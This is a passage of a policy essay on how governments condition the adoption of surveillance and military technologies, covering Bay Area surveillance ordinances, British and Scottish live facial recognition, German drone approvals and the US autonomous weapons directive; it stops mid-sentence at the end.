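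The committee that guided departments through the process got no extra money for the work and assigned one full-time employee to it. It also blamed the delays on the pandemic and the need for legal review. The default rule probably added to the delays, because departments could keep using their old equipment while they waited and had little reason to hurry.

Secure Justice warned the police in June 2023 that they had missed their deadlines. It started legal action in July 2024. The auditors published their report in October 2025, more than six years after the law passed.

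Many tools never needed a vote. California law bars cities from obstructing the investigations of a sheriff or district attorney, so both officials can exempt their technologies by certifying that disclosure would hamper their work. The sheriff had exempted 22 technologies and the district attorney 26. Police officers therefore need the Board's approval to use a GPS tracker, but sheriff's deputies do not.

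All 12 of the later reports that the auditors checked arrived on time, but they often contained little information. In its report on its drones, the fire department wrote only that staff had used them "according to policy". The police posted six reports on emergency use, two of them late, and nobody was responsible for checking whether departments had reported every case.

### Proposition E and the case for it

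In March 2024, San Francisco's voters approved Proposition E, which loosened the ordinance for the police. The police may now use a new surveillance technology for a year before they submit a use policy, and may keep using it until the Board votes on the policy. The City and County of San Francisco's *Proposition E* (2024) bars the Board from disapproving the policy until the police have used the technology for at least a year. Public security cameras now need only the police chief's authorisation. The police also no longer need an approved policy for body-worn cameras or for drones in vehicle pursuits, even if the drones use facial recognition.

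Mayor London Breed, three supervisors and the local Republican Party supported Proposition E, while the local Democratic Party and the ACLU's Northern California branch opposed it (Daily Journal, *How Proposition E reduces oversight of the San Francisco Police Department*). Supporters argued that oversight could delay new tools (KQED, *Proposition E*) and that the changes would help the police prevent and solve crime (Axios, *What to know about San Francisco ballot measures*, 2024). One of the mayor's staff told the Board that a pilot year would let the police "experiment" with new technology and see how it worked (Reason, *Proposition E Would Make It Easier for Police To Surveil San Francisco*).

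The complaint about delay has some support, since no department got a use policy approved in the law's first two years. But this pilot continues unless the Board acts, and by then a refusal means taking the tool away from officers who may have used it for a year.

The public may also learn less from these trials than from ordinary ones. EFF pointed out before the vote that if the police tried a tool and dropped it within the year, residents might never find out. The city could instead have reduced the delay by hiring more reviewers.

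San Francisco's politicians have since proposed both loosening and tightening the rules. In July 2026 the Board was due to consider a bill that would reduce oversight of surveillance technology, as Bultman reported in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (2026). In October the police commission voted 5–1 for a new drone policy, which still needed the Board's approval, according to Solinsky Duryea's *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest* (2026).

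In September, the mayor announced stricter rules for plate readers: deletion of data after 30 days, searches linked to investigations, and regular audits (Solinsky Duryea, *SFPD will now have to delete Flock data after 30 days*, 2026). Similar laws had already failed to prevent questionable searches, according to Sturm in *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’* (2026). If the police are right that the 2023 ordinance constrains them, the 30-day limit also needs a vote of the Board.

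### San Jose's review by level of risk

San Francisco's ordinance puts a device that anonymously counts park visitors through the same process as a police drone. The auditors contrasted this with San Jose, where a city privacy office first rates the risk of each proposed use. The office considers whether the use will help or punish people, how sensitive and identifying the data are, and whether people know about the collection and consent to it.

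| Risk | What San Jose requires |
|---|---|
| Low | The privacy office's approval, usually after a brief review |
| Middle | A use plan, public comment online and annual reports |
| High | All of the above, meetings with residents, a published privacy review and review by the city manager and council |

San Jose's reports are also more informative than San Francisco's. San Jose's gunshot detectors produced 270 alerts in 2023, of which staff classed 172 as correct and 51 as false. From late February to early July, 42 of 129 alerts were false, compared with 9 of 141 in the rest of the year. A councillor can use those figures to decide whether the detectors are worth keeping. The equivalent San Francisco report gave the number of alerts but not how many were correct.

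The auditors recommended that San Francisco amend its law to allow a similar system. The Board refused, replying that the city's technology committee already considered risk in practice and that treating every surveillance technology as risky promoted "equity and consistency across departments".

One clear advantage of the Board's position is that no department can avoid a vote by getting a low rating. Toronto's police make the first rating of their own tools. San Jose gives that job to its privacy office, which reduces the conflict of interest, but an official can still approve a tool there without a vote. San Jose also had four full-time employees and one part-time employee for privacy and AI, so its better reports may be due as much to staffing as to the risk tiers. The auditors do not report how often San Jose has refused a tool, so their comparison is evidence that its process is more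 efficient and produces better reports, but not that it constrains the police more.

### Oakland's commission and the police

Oakland officials spent years planning a city-wide surveillance centre, largely in secret. When the plan reached a public hearing, the outcry forced the council to scale it back. In January 2016, the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers. A later ordinance requires the council to consider the commission's recommendation before voting on a surveillance tool.

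The commission has narrowed or stopped several proposals. In 2020 its members objected to a $75,000 grant for cameras that would sit on private property in Chinatown and share footage with the police. The sponsors withdrew the proposal after members indicated that they could not recommend it, and the money went to street lighting. The council later approved police drones, but only models with no capabilities beyond those in the use policy, and the police could not spend city funds on them.

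While reviewing a crime analysis tool, commissioners found that it included predictive policing software, which forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. They proposed banning both predictive policing and biometric surveillance, and the ban took effect in January 2021. A purchasing office that checked only the product's price and stated purpose might well have missed the predictive function.

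The dispute over plate readers lasted much longer. The commission began reviewing them in March 2019, and in February 2021 it recommended that the council impose a two-year ban on police use of them. The police had not carried out regular audits, recorded requests to share the data or given the council annual reports. They kept the data for two years, although the commission found most searches took place within 48 hours of collection. It found only one case in which the readers had been instrumental in solving a crime.

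Brian Hofer, the commission's chair, sued the city later that year. The suit accused the police of withholding information from the commission, using a drone twice without an emergency and sharing surveillance data with federal agencies in violation of the use policy. The police kept using plate readers during the case. Pandey and Saxena attribute part of the problem to the commission's lack of full-time staff, since volunteers had to get information from a police department that could ignore them.

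By July 2024 the Oakland police had Flock cameras, and they have since argued for expanding the network. Police figures reported by Local News Matters include a fall in carjackings from 40 a month before the installation to 24 afterwards. The police credit the cameras, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

The Oakland ordinance worked quite well for proposals that needed a vote and poorly for equipment the police already had. The commission could delay a new tool by asking for more information, but the police could keep using their existing plate readers without answering its requests.

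### San Diego's streetlights

Starting in 2016, San Diego installed more than 3,000 streetlights with cameras and sensors to save energy and help manage traffic. The public later discovered that the police had used the footage in investigations. In September 2020 the mayor ordered the cameras and sensors turned off until the city had an ordinance, as Wray reported in *San Diego’s surveillance tech ordinance receives approval* (2022).

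The mayor's order stopped the cameras but did not specify how strict the ordinance had to be. The council passed one in August 2022 that covered new and existing technology, with a one-year grace period for existing tools. It exempted police officers on federal task forces because the police chief said federal agencies forbid them to disclose what they use. In 2024 the council cut many of the ordinance's transparency provisions, according to EFF.

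San Diego's council reviewed the police department's surveillance tools on 9 December 2025. After nearly six hours of testimony and debate, it approved the continued use of all 54, including the streetlights and their plate readers, according to the local reporter Tamrat. Approving so many tools together makes it hard to refuse just one. A public backlash and a mayor's order had shut off the city's cameras two years before there was an ordinance.

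### What few refusals can mean

One refusal among roughly 190 technologies does not by itself show that the votes are a rubber stamp, because the police choose what to propose, and a department that expects to lose a vote can decide not to ask for one. The table uses invented numbers to show how two very different cities could have the same refusal rate. Critics do argue that ordinances mainly legitimise surveillance, and some Oakland officials say that the commission's endorsement makes council votes easier.

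| What became of ten tools the police wanted | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| The police dropped the idea before proposing it | 3 | 0 |
| The police withdrew the proposal | 2 | 0 |
| The council approved it with tighter limits | 4 | 1 |
| The council approved it unchanged | 1 | 9 |
| The council refused it | 0 | 0 |

Neither council refused any request, but City A's police got only half the tools they wanted, most of them with tighter limits. In Oakland, some proposals were narrowed and others were withdrawn. A count of final votes alone would miss the Chinatown cameras.

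A tool can also be missing from the council's agenda because the police are using it without permission. In Seattle, a detective acquired facial recognition software from Clearview AI without following the ordinance, and the public learned of it through a records request in 2020. Investigators found that the detective had acted alone, and the department issued a reprimand. When police propose few tools, they may therefore be showing restraint or evading the ordinance, and it is impossible to tell which from the council's voting record.

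Comparing each draft use policy with the final one would show what the review changed, and the minutes of advisory committees would show which proposals were withdrawn. Contracts, invoices and free-trial agreements would show which tools the police acquired without a vote. Logs of use would show whether a policy changed behaviour. In Oakland, a speaker at a commission meeting said that the police had used cell-site simulators, which imitate phone masts to track phones, dozens of times in 2007 but only three times since the ordinance passed. Logs could confirm those figures, though they would not prove that the ordinance caused the drop.

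Purchases that the police considered but dropped early are the hardest to find, though emails with vendors can help. Crockford (2019) reported that campaigners requested the Cambridge police department's correspondence with the doorbell-camera company Ring in 2019 and found no reply to the company's latest approach. The department may simply not have got round to answering. San Francisco has a more systematic source, because departments must complete a questionnaire on whether a product counts as surveillance technology before they start buying it. If the city published every completed questionnaire, anyone could see which products never reached the Board.

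Even good records may not explain why the police dropped a tool. Southerland doubts that anyone will know, in many cases, whether the reason was the law, a committee's advice or something else. Comparing cities would help. Researchers could choose one product, such as Flock's plate readers, track which police departments adopted it before and after their cities passed ordinances, and compare them with departments in similar cities that never passed one. Cities that pass ordinances probably worried more about surveillance to begin with, so researchers would have to account for that difference.

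## Law first or deployment first: live facial recognition in Britain

Police in England and Wales began using live facial recognition without a law written for it, and the government now plans to pass one. Police Scotland, the country's single national force, wants the technology but has never used it on the public. Scotland's biometrics commissioner is asking for a law first.

In a typical deployment, police park a van with cameras on a busy street and check passing faces against a watchlist of people they are looking for. The system immediately deletes images of faces that don't match. If it finds a possible match, an officer decides whether to approach the person, according to the Home Office, the British interior ministry.

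### The trials in London

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, first tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016. Computer Weekly counted nine more trials, the last in February 2019. The London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent group that advises the mayor, made its first recommendations in July 2018, according to the Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel delivers recommendations for use of facial recognition* (2018). The Met responded by publishing information about the trials and letting the panel observe them.

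In May 2019 the panel advised that police should use live facial recognition (LFR) only if they could meet five conditions. The Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019) lists them. The panel had no power to enforce the conditions. It did not oppose the technology, and wrote that the ethical issues "do not amount to reasons not to use LFR at all". But it asked the Met to hold no more trials until the force had reviewed two independent evaluations and was confident of meeting the conditions.

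The Met held no more trials, perhaps partly because of the advice, or perhaps because it had finished the ten it wanted. On 24 January 2020 it announced that regular use would begin within about four weeks (Thompson, 2020, *MPS announces operational use of live facial recognition*). The Met first deployed the technology in Stratford, east London, on 11 February. The same day, the London Assembly member Siân Berry complained that the Met had not satisfied the panel's conditions (London Assembly, 2020, *Met facial going live today 'yet another infringement of basic rights'*).

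### Had the Met met the five conditions?

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, two University of Essex researchers, watched the last six trials and described them in *London Met Police Trial of Facial Recognition Tech Report 2*. They could assess 42 matches. Operators dismissed 16 as not credible, and four people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22 and found that 14 had been misidentified.

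One of the panel's conditions was that the benefits to public safety must outweigh any public distrust. Eight correct stops in six deployments is a modest benefit, and the evidence on distrust was mainly a survey in which 57% of Londoners found police use acceptable. The panel did not explain how to weigh arrests against distrust, so no result could have shown that the Met had failed to meet the condition.

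The panel also wanted evidence that the technology would not produce gender or racial bias in policing. The Met had some data from its own trials, but the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, did not publish its evaluation of the Met's algorithm until 2023. It found no statistically significant bias as long as police set the software appropriately, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Criminal Justice Committee* (2026). This finding came three years too late to support the Met's decision to start. The evaluation also covered only the software, and police could still cause bias by parking the vans mainly in Black neighbourhoods.

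Another condition required the police to assess and authorise each deployment as necessary and proportionate for a specific purpose. To meet it, the Met planned to choose places where serious offenders were likely to be and to draw up a separate watchlist of up to 2,500 people each time. The list would "predominantly" contain suspects in serious violence, gun and knife crime, or child sexual exploitation, so it could include others. The police themselves would judge whether a deployment was proportionate.

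Operators had to understand the software's risks and know that they were accountable. The Met could train them, but in the trials nearly two thirds of the people officers stopped had been misidentified, even after operators had removed the matches they doubted.

The remaining condition was that the Met and the mayor's policing office develop strict guidelines. Police Professional's *MPS warned operational use of LFR could fall outside legal framework* reported that the Met promised clear signs at each site and no connection to existing CCTV or number-plate cameras. According to Tech Monitor, the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, accepted that the Met had considered its guidance. Guidelines therefore existed, but no one outside the police had to confirm that they were strict.

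A board with the power to refuse could reasonably have done so over bias alone. The panel could only advise, so the Met decided for itself whether it was ready.

### The Bridges judgment

In August 2020, six months after the Met's launch, the Court of Appeal ruled against another force in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had been near the force's cameras while shopping in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. A lower court rejected his case in 2019, but the Court of Appeal accepted three of his five arguments.

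The court found that the force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, which made the interference with people's privacy unlawful. It also found the force's data protection impact assessment inadequate. The force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its legal duty to consider equality required. The manufacturer had kept details of the training data confidential, but the court did not accept that as an excuse.

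This duty resembles the panel's condition on bias, but a force cannot cancel it, and Bridges could ask a court to enforce it. The judgment therefore bound the South Wales force in a way the panel could not bind London's, but it came only after the South Wales force had scanned a great many people.

But the court rejected the argument that the force's use had been disproportionate, and it did not ban the technology. The judgment constrained police discretion, but forces could comply by writing tighter rules on watchlists and locations and having the software tested. A later challenge to the Met failed, as Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026) noted, even though Britain's equality regulator had intervened because it believed the Met was acting unlawfully.

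### How much police use it now

By December 2025, ten police forces in England and Wales had used live facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police's annual report on the technology recorded 203 deployments in the year to September 2025, with about 3.1 million faces scanned and 962 arrests. Ten of the roughly 2,000 alerts were false.

That is about one error in 200 alerts, compared with 14 wrong stops out of 22 in the trials that Fussey and Murray watched. The two figures measure slightly different things, but that difference is far too small to explain the improvement. The trial results were a good reason to refuse the tool in 2019 but no longer are, which is an argument for retesting rejected tools.

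Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. Whether this is evidence of bias depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce at least eight out of ten about one time in 18. If a quarter were, it would do so about one time in 2,400. A police force that wants to rule out bias therefore needs to estimate the racial makeup of the people it scans, as well as count its errors.

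The police case rests mainly on the arrests. More than a quarter of the 962 concerned violence against women and girls, and others concerned offences such as robbery and knife crime. Police also point to a pilot in Croydon, south London, where they attached cameras to street furniture instead of vans. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the pilot led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year.

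The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but they don't show how many of those people the police would have caught anyway, or how many arrests led to convictions. The fall in crime is weaker evidence that the cameras work, because many other things can change in a year. As for the drawbacks, the year's figures imply that the Met scanned about 3,300 people for each arrest, nearly all of them people the police weren't looking for.

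Police have also found new uses for the cameras. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival they stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or registration rules. When the Met began using live facial recognition in 2020, it described its watchlists as images of wanted people. Most of the 86 were apparently doing nothing that justified an arrest, so police were also using the cameras to check on people they supervise. There may be a good case for this, but it is a different purpose from finding wanted people, and the Met did not need new permission from an outside body to add it.

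English police forces sometimes stop using live facial recognition. Computer Weekly reported that Essex Police had halted its deployments until it reduced the risks of bias and inaccuracy. The halt is a real constraint, but the force imposed it on itself and can lift it.

### A statute after the vans

The Home Office opened its consultation on a new law on 4 December 2025. Ministers argued that the existing rules were too hard to understand. Someone in Croydon who wanted to know why the police could scan their face would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the force's own policies and assessments.

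In January 2026, while the consultation was still open, the Home Office announced a major expansion of the technology, including 40 new vans, according to Biometric Update's *Scottish biometrics commissioner calls for LFR law before police deployment*. The consultation closed on 12 February. Ministers had promised to respond within 12 weeks, but did not do so until 4 November, about six months late. The government therefore funded deployment well before it had settled even the outline of the law.

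In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), ministers promise a statute that covers law enforcement and other public bodies. They also promise a new independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards, and they want the law to support the "adoption of emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies".

Some of the promised conditions are much stronger than others. Independent testing for bias by age, gender and race could keep a bad tool out of use, if someone sets a pass mark. The rule on where police can use live facial recognition looks weak. They could use it only when they "believe wanted people could be present in an area", and an officer with a list of 2,500 people could sincerely believe that about almost any busy street in London.

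The new body could not ban a tool by itself, but in extreme cases it could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules. The London panel could not do that. The injunction would come after a breach, whereas the EU's rule normally requires a judge or independent authority to approve each use beforehand.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but raised seven unanswered questions. He asks which safeguards will be in the statute and which in a code of practice, how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and who will decide whether each technology works and is acceptable. He also asks what meaningful oversight will involve, where national standards will come from, how the rules will be enforced against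 businesses, and whether the new body will have enough resources.

The most important question for adoption is who judges each technology. If the new body must approve a tool before any force uses it, the police will face a legal precondition they cannot waive. If each chief constable decides instead, the law will mostly set rules for how forces use a tool.

The split between statute and code also matters because a code is usually easier to change. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, recommends putting general rules and key safeguards in the statute and the details in secondary rules. The safeguards would still be weak unless Parliament itself decided what counts as a sufficient reason to scan a crowd. As of mid-November 2026, the government had not put the bill before Parliament.

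### Scotland says no, and the police keep planning

Police Scotland's *Policing 2026* strategy included a plan to introduce live facial recognition. A committee of the Scottish Parliament began an inquiry in October 2019 and reported in February 2020, the month the Met started using the technology regularly. The committee found "no justifiable basis for Police Scotland to invest in this technology", according to the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch.

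The committee left open the possibility of using live facial recognition later. According to DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, the committee wanted the police first to demonstrate a legal basis, show that they complied with human rights and data protection law, and remove bias against ethnic minorities. It also asked the government to regulate the technology explicitly.

Scotland then built broader oversight. The first Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, Brian Plastow, took office in 2021, and Parliament approved a statutory code of practice on biometric data in November 2022. In June 2023 the police began using a "Rights Based Pathway", a procedure for considering the ethics of a new technology and consulting the public. None of these was a law specifically on live facial recognition.

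In 2025 the police, the commissioner and the Scottish Police Authority, the civilian board that oversees the force, held a "national conversation" on live facial recognition. The Authority's *National Conversation on Live Facial Recognition* (2025) reports that most of the written submissions opposed the technology and that one common objection was the lack of primary legislation (an act of parliament).

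On 21 August 2025, senior Police Scotland officers told the board that they had decided "to move ahead with the future use of LFR", in the words of the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Police Scotland confirms intentions on future use of Live Facial Recognition* (2025). The force's paper for a board committee the next month, the Scottish Police Authority's *Live Facial Recognition* (2025), refers to "the Chief Constable's decision to progress". The force had not yet worked out the business case, policy, operating procedures or costs.

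The board later described the situation differently. Alasdair Hay (2026), who chairs the committee that received the September paper, wrote in *Live Facial Recognition* that "no decision has been made regarding the implementation or otherwise of LFR." He said the police had decided only to keep exploring the technology. He estimated that it could take 18 to 24 months for the force to present a business case and the board to decide, which would put the decision between August 2027 and February 2028.

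Hay also said the board expects the police to first write a code of practice specific to live facial recognition and a full set of impact assessments, and to consult the public on them. The code must cover the purposes of deployment, how the police compile and clean watchlists, how they will inform the public, the thresholds for deployment and who may authorise it.

These are sensible topics, and the Bridges judgment shows why a force needs rules on watchlists. But the board has not said how accurate the software must be or how serious a crime must be to justify scanning a crowd. The police will propose answers when they write the first draft, and the board will have to decide whether those answers are strict enough.

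### The commissioner's case for a law first

Plastow supports the technology and thinks it could help against organised crime, terrorism and male violence against women and girls. In his March 2026 letter to the Scottish Parliament's justice committee, he ranked the legal options. An act of the Scottish Parliament would be the "gold standard", and special provisions in his own statutory code would be second best. He ranked the approach in England and Wales third because it relies on the police's common law powers, which come from court decisions rather than statute.

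In *Live Facial Recognition (LFR) in UK Policing* (2026), the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner urged the new justice secretary, Neil Gray, to legislate first. He wrote that England and Wales had "put the cart before the horse" by paying for the technology before proposing a law. He argued that an act would let elected members debate the technology in full and give the police legal certainty.

Plastow expects a law to legitimise police use as well as limit it, and he presents this as an advantage. He also called it "inconceivable" that Police Scotland would not want the technology. His proposal deals mainly with the terms on which police adopt the technology, and much less with whether they should adopt it.

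Gray (2026) replied on 11 June that it would be "premature" to commit to considering a law, because the police did not expect to submit a business case before 2027–28 and the government wanted to study the British bill. Gray wrote that any use must be lawful, but the Scottish Government believes the police could already use the technology lawfully under existing rules. Computer Weekly nevertheless reported the letter as confirming that Scotland, unlike England, would ensure lawful use before deployment.

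The government repeated that position in October 2026. *Live facial recognition under 'active consideration' for football disorder* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the deployment of new technology "an operational matter for the chief constable", with scrutiny by the board, as long as it complied with data protection law, human rights law and the commissioner's code. The government has therefore not promised a law or made one a precondition, although the governing party's conference voted for that in October 2025.

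If ministers wait for the business case before they start on a bill, the police could be ready to deploy long before the bill becomes law. Ministers would then have to ask the police to wait, or let them start without the law. Under the EU's rule, the police cannot use live identification without a national law. *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech* (O'Sullivan, 2026) quotes Webster as saying there is "nothing to stop Police Scotland procuring the equipment and using it", although he expected the force to have to go through the board's process.

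The commissioner's code may be a weaker substitute than it seems. Webster considers it undecided whether the code would cover live facial recognition, while Plastow is sure that it covers facial images. Plastow also told Parliament that a revised code would not need a full vote, whereas Gray wrote that changing it would require ministers to lay regulations under the "affirmative" procedure, which needs Parliament's approval. Plastow has only three staff and expects more complaints than they could handle if the police go ahead without an act.

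The code does not bind every police officer in Scotland either. The British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, already have access to live facial recognition and are outside Plastow's remit (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation*). They began a pilot at English railway stations in February 2026. If they brought the cameras to a station in Glasgow, neither Plastow's code nor Police Scotland's future one would apply.

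### Are Scotland's conditions coming before the decision?

The police have wanted the technology since at least the *Policing 2026* strategy, and there is little sign that they might change their minds. The wording of the September 2025 paper suggests that they regard the matter as settled. That same month, the previous justice secretary urged a "careful, phased approach to its introduction", according to minutes from the Scottish Government (2025). In August 2026, the chief inspector of Scottish policing called on the government and the police to "be ambitious" with such tools (STV News, *Police urged to consider facial recognition to tackle crime and football violence*). Webster expects Police Scotland to deploy the technology at some point.

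But wanting a tool is different from adopting it, and someone wants nearly every tool that reaches a board. The Scottish Police Authority (2026) confirmed in March, in reply to a freedom of information request, that nobody had tested, piloted or bought live facial recognition for Police Scotland. The force planned an internal demonstration for November 2026 that would not scan the public. A refusal in 2027 would take no equipment away from officers and waste little money.

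Scotland's conditions therefore come after the police decided they wanted to use live facial recognition but before they adopt it. Whether the conditions can still prevent adoption depends on the board. Hay's account implies that the board will decide on the business case, while the government calls deployment the chief constable's decision under the board's scrutiny. If the board and the chief constable disagreed, it isn't clear whose decision would stand. The board could settle this now by stating publicly that the police may not deploy without its approval and listing the results that would lead it to refuse.

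Smaller projects could also weaken the board's position. Police Scotland wants to pilot BriefCam, which searches recorded CCTV footage, in Aberdeen. The software can recognise faces, but the proposal excludes that function. If the pilot succeeds, turning on face matching will be much easier than buying a new system.

### What the comparison can show

| | England and Wales | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
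| First police use on the public | 2016, as a trial | None |
| Number of regional or national forces | 43 regional forces | One national force |
| Existing code | A general code on surveillance cameras | A statutory code on police biometric data |
| Who decides on adoption | Each chief constable | The board expects to decide, but ministers call deployment an operational matter |
| Specific law | Promised, with no bill by mid-November 2026 | No commitment |

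Scotland's caution may be only part of the reason for the difference in use. The 2020 report probably made it harder for the police to go ahead, and the board has since asked for a good deal of work. But Police Scotland might have been slow to adopt live facial recognition even without any conditions, because a watchlist needs clear photographs and the force's photographs of people it had arrested used to be too poor for the national police database. It has since bought better cameras for its custody suites.

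The structure of policing also affects adoption. England and Wales have 43 forces, so it takes only one enthusiastic chief constable for use to begin somewhere. Scotland has one force and one board, and if either hesitates, adoption is delayed across the whole country. The Home Office also pays for facial recognition vans in England and Wales, while Scotland would have to fund its own.

Scotland can learn from millions of English scans, so waiting is more valuable for Scotland than it would have been for London in 2020. But use in England also puts pressure on Scotland to adopt the technology. Plastow warned that organised criminals might move north if Scotland went without it, although he gave no evidence that this had happened.

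If a Scottish minister asks for two more years of preparation, some dangerous people will probably remain free for longer, even if nobody moves north. If Police Scotland used live facial recognition to make arrests at the Met's rate per resident, it would make roughly 600 a year. That estimate is probably too high, because London is denser and the Met uses the technology intensively. The police would also catch some of those people without it.

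England's experience shows that a law can still follow deployment, but that deployment changes what lawmakers can realistically do. By November 2026, ministers were writing rules for a tool that they had paid to expand and were praising as the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. They could still restrict it, but a statute removing it from the streets was no longer realistic, while Scotland's Parliament could still choose to pass one.

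Retrospective facial recognition, which searches police photographs after a crime, offers a cleaner comparison. Forces across Britain, including Police Scotland, were already using the same software in the national police database. In December 2025, the Home Office published a National Physical Laboratory study showing that the software made significantly more false matches for some groups, especially Black women. Police Scotland immediately suspended its use of the software and, according to Plastow, was the only British force to do so.

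All the forces had the same test result at the same time, and Police Scotland gave up a tool it had already adopted. This suggests that Scotland's caution comes partly from its police leadership or oversight, and not just from the order in which it makes decisions. But Police Scotland also lost little by suspending the tool, since about 98% of its searches in 2024–25 had produced no potential match. The force plans to adopt a replacement in which the laboratory found no statistically significant bias.

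## Setting conditions on armed drones and military AI

Police Scotland proposes to pilot BriefCam without its face-matching function. Germany did something similar with military drones in 2018, when it leased aircraft that could carry missiles but left the decision on arming them to a later vote in parliament. Parliament held that vote in April 2022, six weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

### Germany's eight-year debate

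In 2014 the defence committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, held a public hearing on the law and ethics of armed drones. In March 2018 the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats stated in their coalition agreement that the Bundestag would decide on arming drones only after a detailed legal and ethical assessment, and after the government had worked out a concept for using them.

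Germany then leased five Heron TP drones from Israel. Operating them would cost €717 million over nine years, and basing them in Israel another €176 million. The government committed this money and chose the missile before any vote on arming the drones. The missiles later cost €152 million, about a sixth of what it had committed to the aircraft.

An assessment would have satisfied the 2018 terms whatever it concluded. In 2020 the defence ministry held a series of discussions, mostly without an audience, and reported to the Bundestag that armed drones were lawful. It compared them to fighter jets, because a person would always decide whether to fire. Critics complained that supporters of armed drones dominated the discussions.

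The Social Democrats seemed ready to agree by the middle of that year. They wanted fully automated drones and extrajudicial killings ruled out, and the defence ministry had already promised both. But in December their co-leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, said that the public debate had not gone far enough, and the party refused. The finance ministry has to submit any defence contract above €25 million to the Bundestag's budget committee. The finance minister, Olaf Scholz, was a Social Democrat, and his ministry didn't forward the proposal. The party's own defence spokesman resigned in protest.

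The Social Democrats refused despite almost €900 million in commitments, which is evidence against a strong version of lock-in. But they were able to refuse because they controlled a step in the budget process, even though the drones had not failed any condition.

Scholz became chancellor after the 2021 election. His coalition with the Greens and the Free Democrats agreed that November to allow armed drones under "binding and transparent" conditions. In April 2022 the budget and defence committees approved 140 missiles, 60 of them for training.

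The conditions require the Bundestag to pass a separate resolution for each deployment area before German troops can use armed drones in combat there. Each resolution must set out the legal limits. Crews must work from the area of operations. The conditions also prohibit targeted killings.

Most of the conditions restated existing rules. German troops already needed the Bundestag's approval for armed missions abroad, and the ministry had already ruled out extrajudicial killings. The condition on crews added a restriction, because they could technically have flown the drones from Germany by satellite. It responded to a fear that soldiers would kill more readily from a distance.

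Three months before Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's new coalition had promised to allow armed drones, so the war probably didn't decide whether Germany armed them, though it may well have decided the timing. Three days after the invasion, Scholz told the Bundestag that the government would press ahead with the armed Heron. The debate over arming drones explains much of the wait between 2018 and 2022, and probably the condition on crews too.

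### Loitering munitions in 2026

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and then destroys itself by striking a target. On 25 February 2026, the Bundestag's budget committee approved the first orders, worth €540 million, with two German companies, Helsing and Stark Defence, according to *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026). The first drones will go to Germany's brigade in Lithuania, and the government plans to buy tens of thousands.

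AI matters more in the HX-2 than in the Heron, which a crew flies by remote control. Helsing advertises that the HX-2 can find a target again after losing its data link, and that a human makes the critical decisions.

The committee cut the planned spending from about €4.4 billion to a limit of €2 billion, according to Militarnyi's *Bundestag Cuts Funding for Kamikaze Drones for German Army*. Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) reports that each company can receive up to €1 billion, and that any order beyond that needs another vote in parliament. The ministry must also report on future spending under the seven-year agreements (DroneXL, 2026).

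| | Heron TP missiles, 2022 | Loitering munitions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for combat use | A Bundestag resolution for each area of deployment | No special condition reported |
| Crews | Must work from the area of operations | No condition reported |
| Targets | No targeted killings | No special condition reported |
| Performance | The missile's details are secret | The drones must meet qualification standards before the ministry can spend the full amount |
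| Quantity | 140 missiles | A new vote if orders exceed €1 billion per company |

osna.fm's *German Bundestag Approves €150 Million to Procure Loitering “Kamikaze” Drones* reports the qualification standards. They are a precondition that a product can fail, unlike the 2018 terms. The spending limit also binds the ministry, and Grosswald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* describes it as a veto over scale. But none of the reported conditions covers what the software may do if it loses contact with its operator. General law still applies, and the contracts may contain rules that the government hasn't published.

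The Greens did object to the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. Shortly before the vote, IMI, a German antimilitarist research group, complained that there was hardly any political debate left, only a discussion of whether the drones worked. The war is the most likely reason for this change. In 2020, supporters argued that armed drones would protect German soldiers on missions abroad, and critics could reply that none had died from hostile action since 2014. By 2026, the purpose was to deter Russia, and members of parliament were mainly asking how many drones to buy and whether they would work.

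The ministry also negotiated an innovation clause so that the drones can be updated, according to Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026). That is sensible in a fast-moving war, but an update could give a drone more autonomy than the version the committee approved. The committee could require the ministry to seek approval again before accepting such an update, as the ministry must before spending more.

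### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The United States has a standing procedure for setting conditions on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The department first issued the directive in 2012.

The directive requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. It "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", the official in charge of the 2023 revision told Breaking Defense (2023). It also doesn't require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in the policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

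The exemptions cover a great deal:

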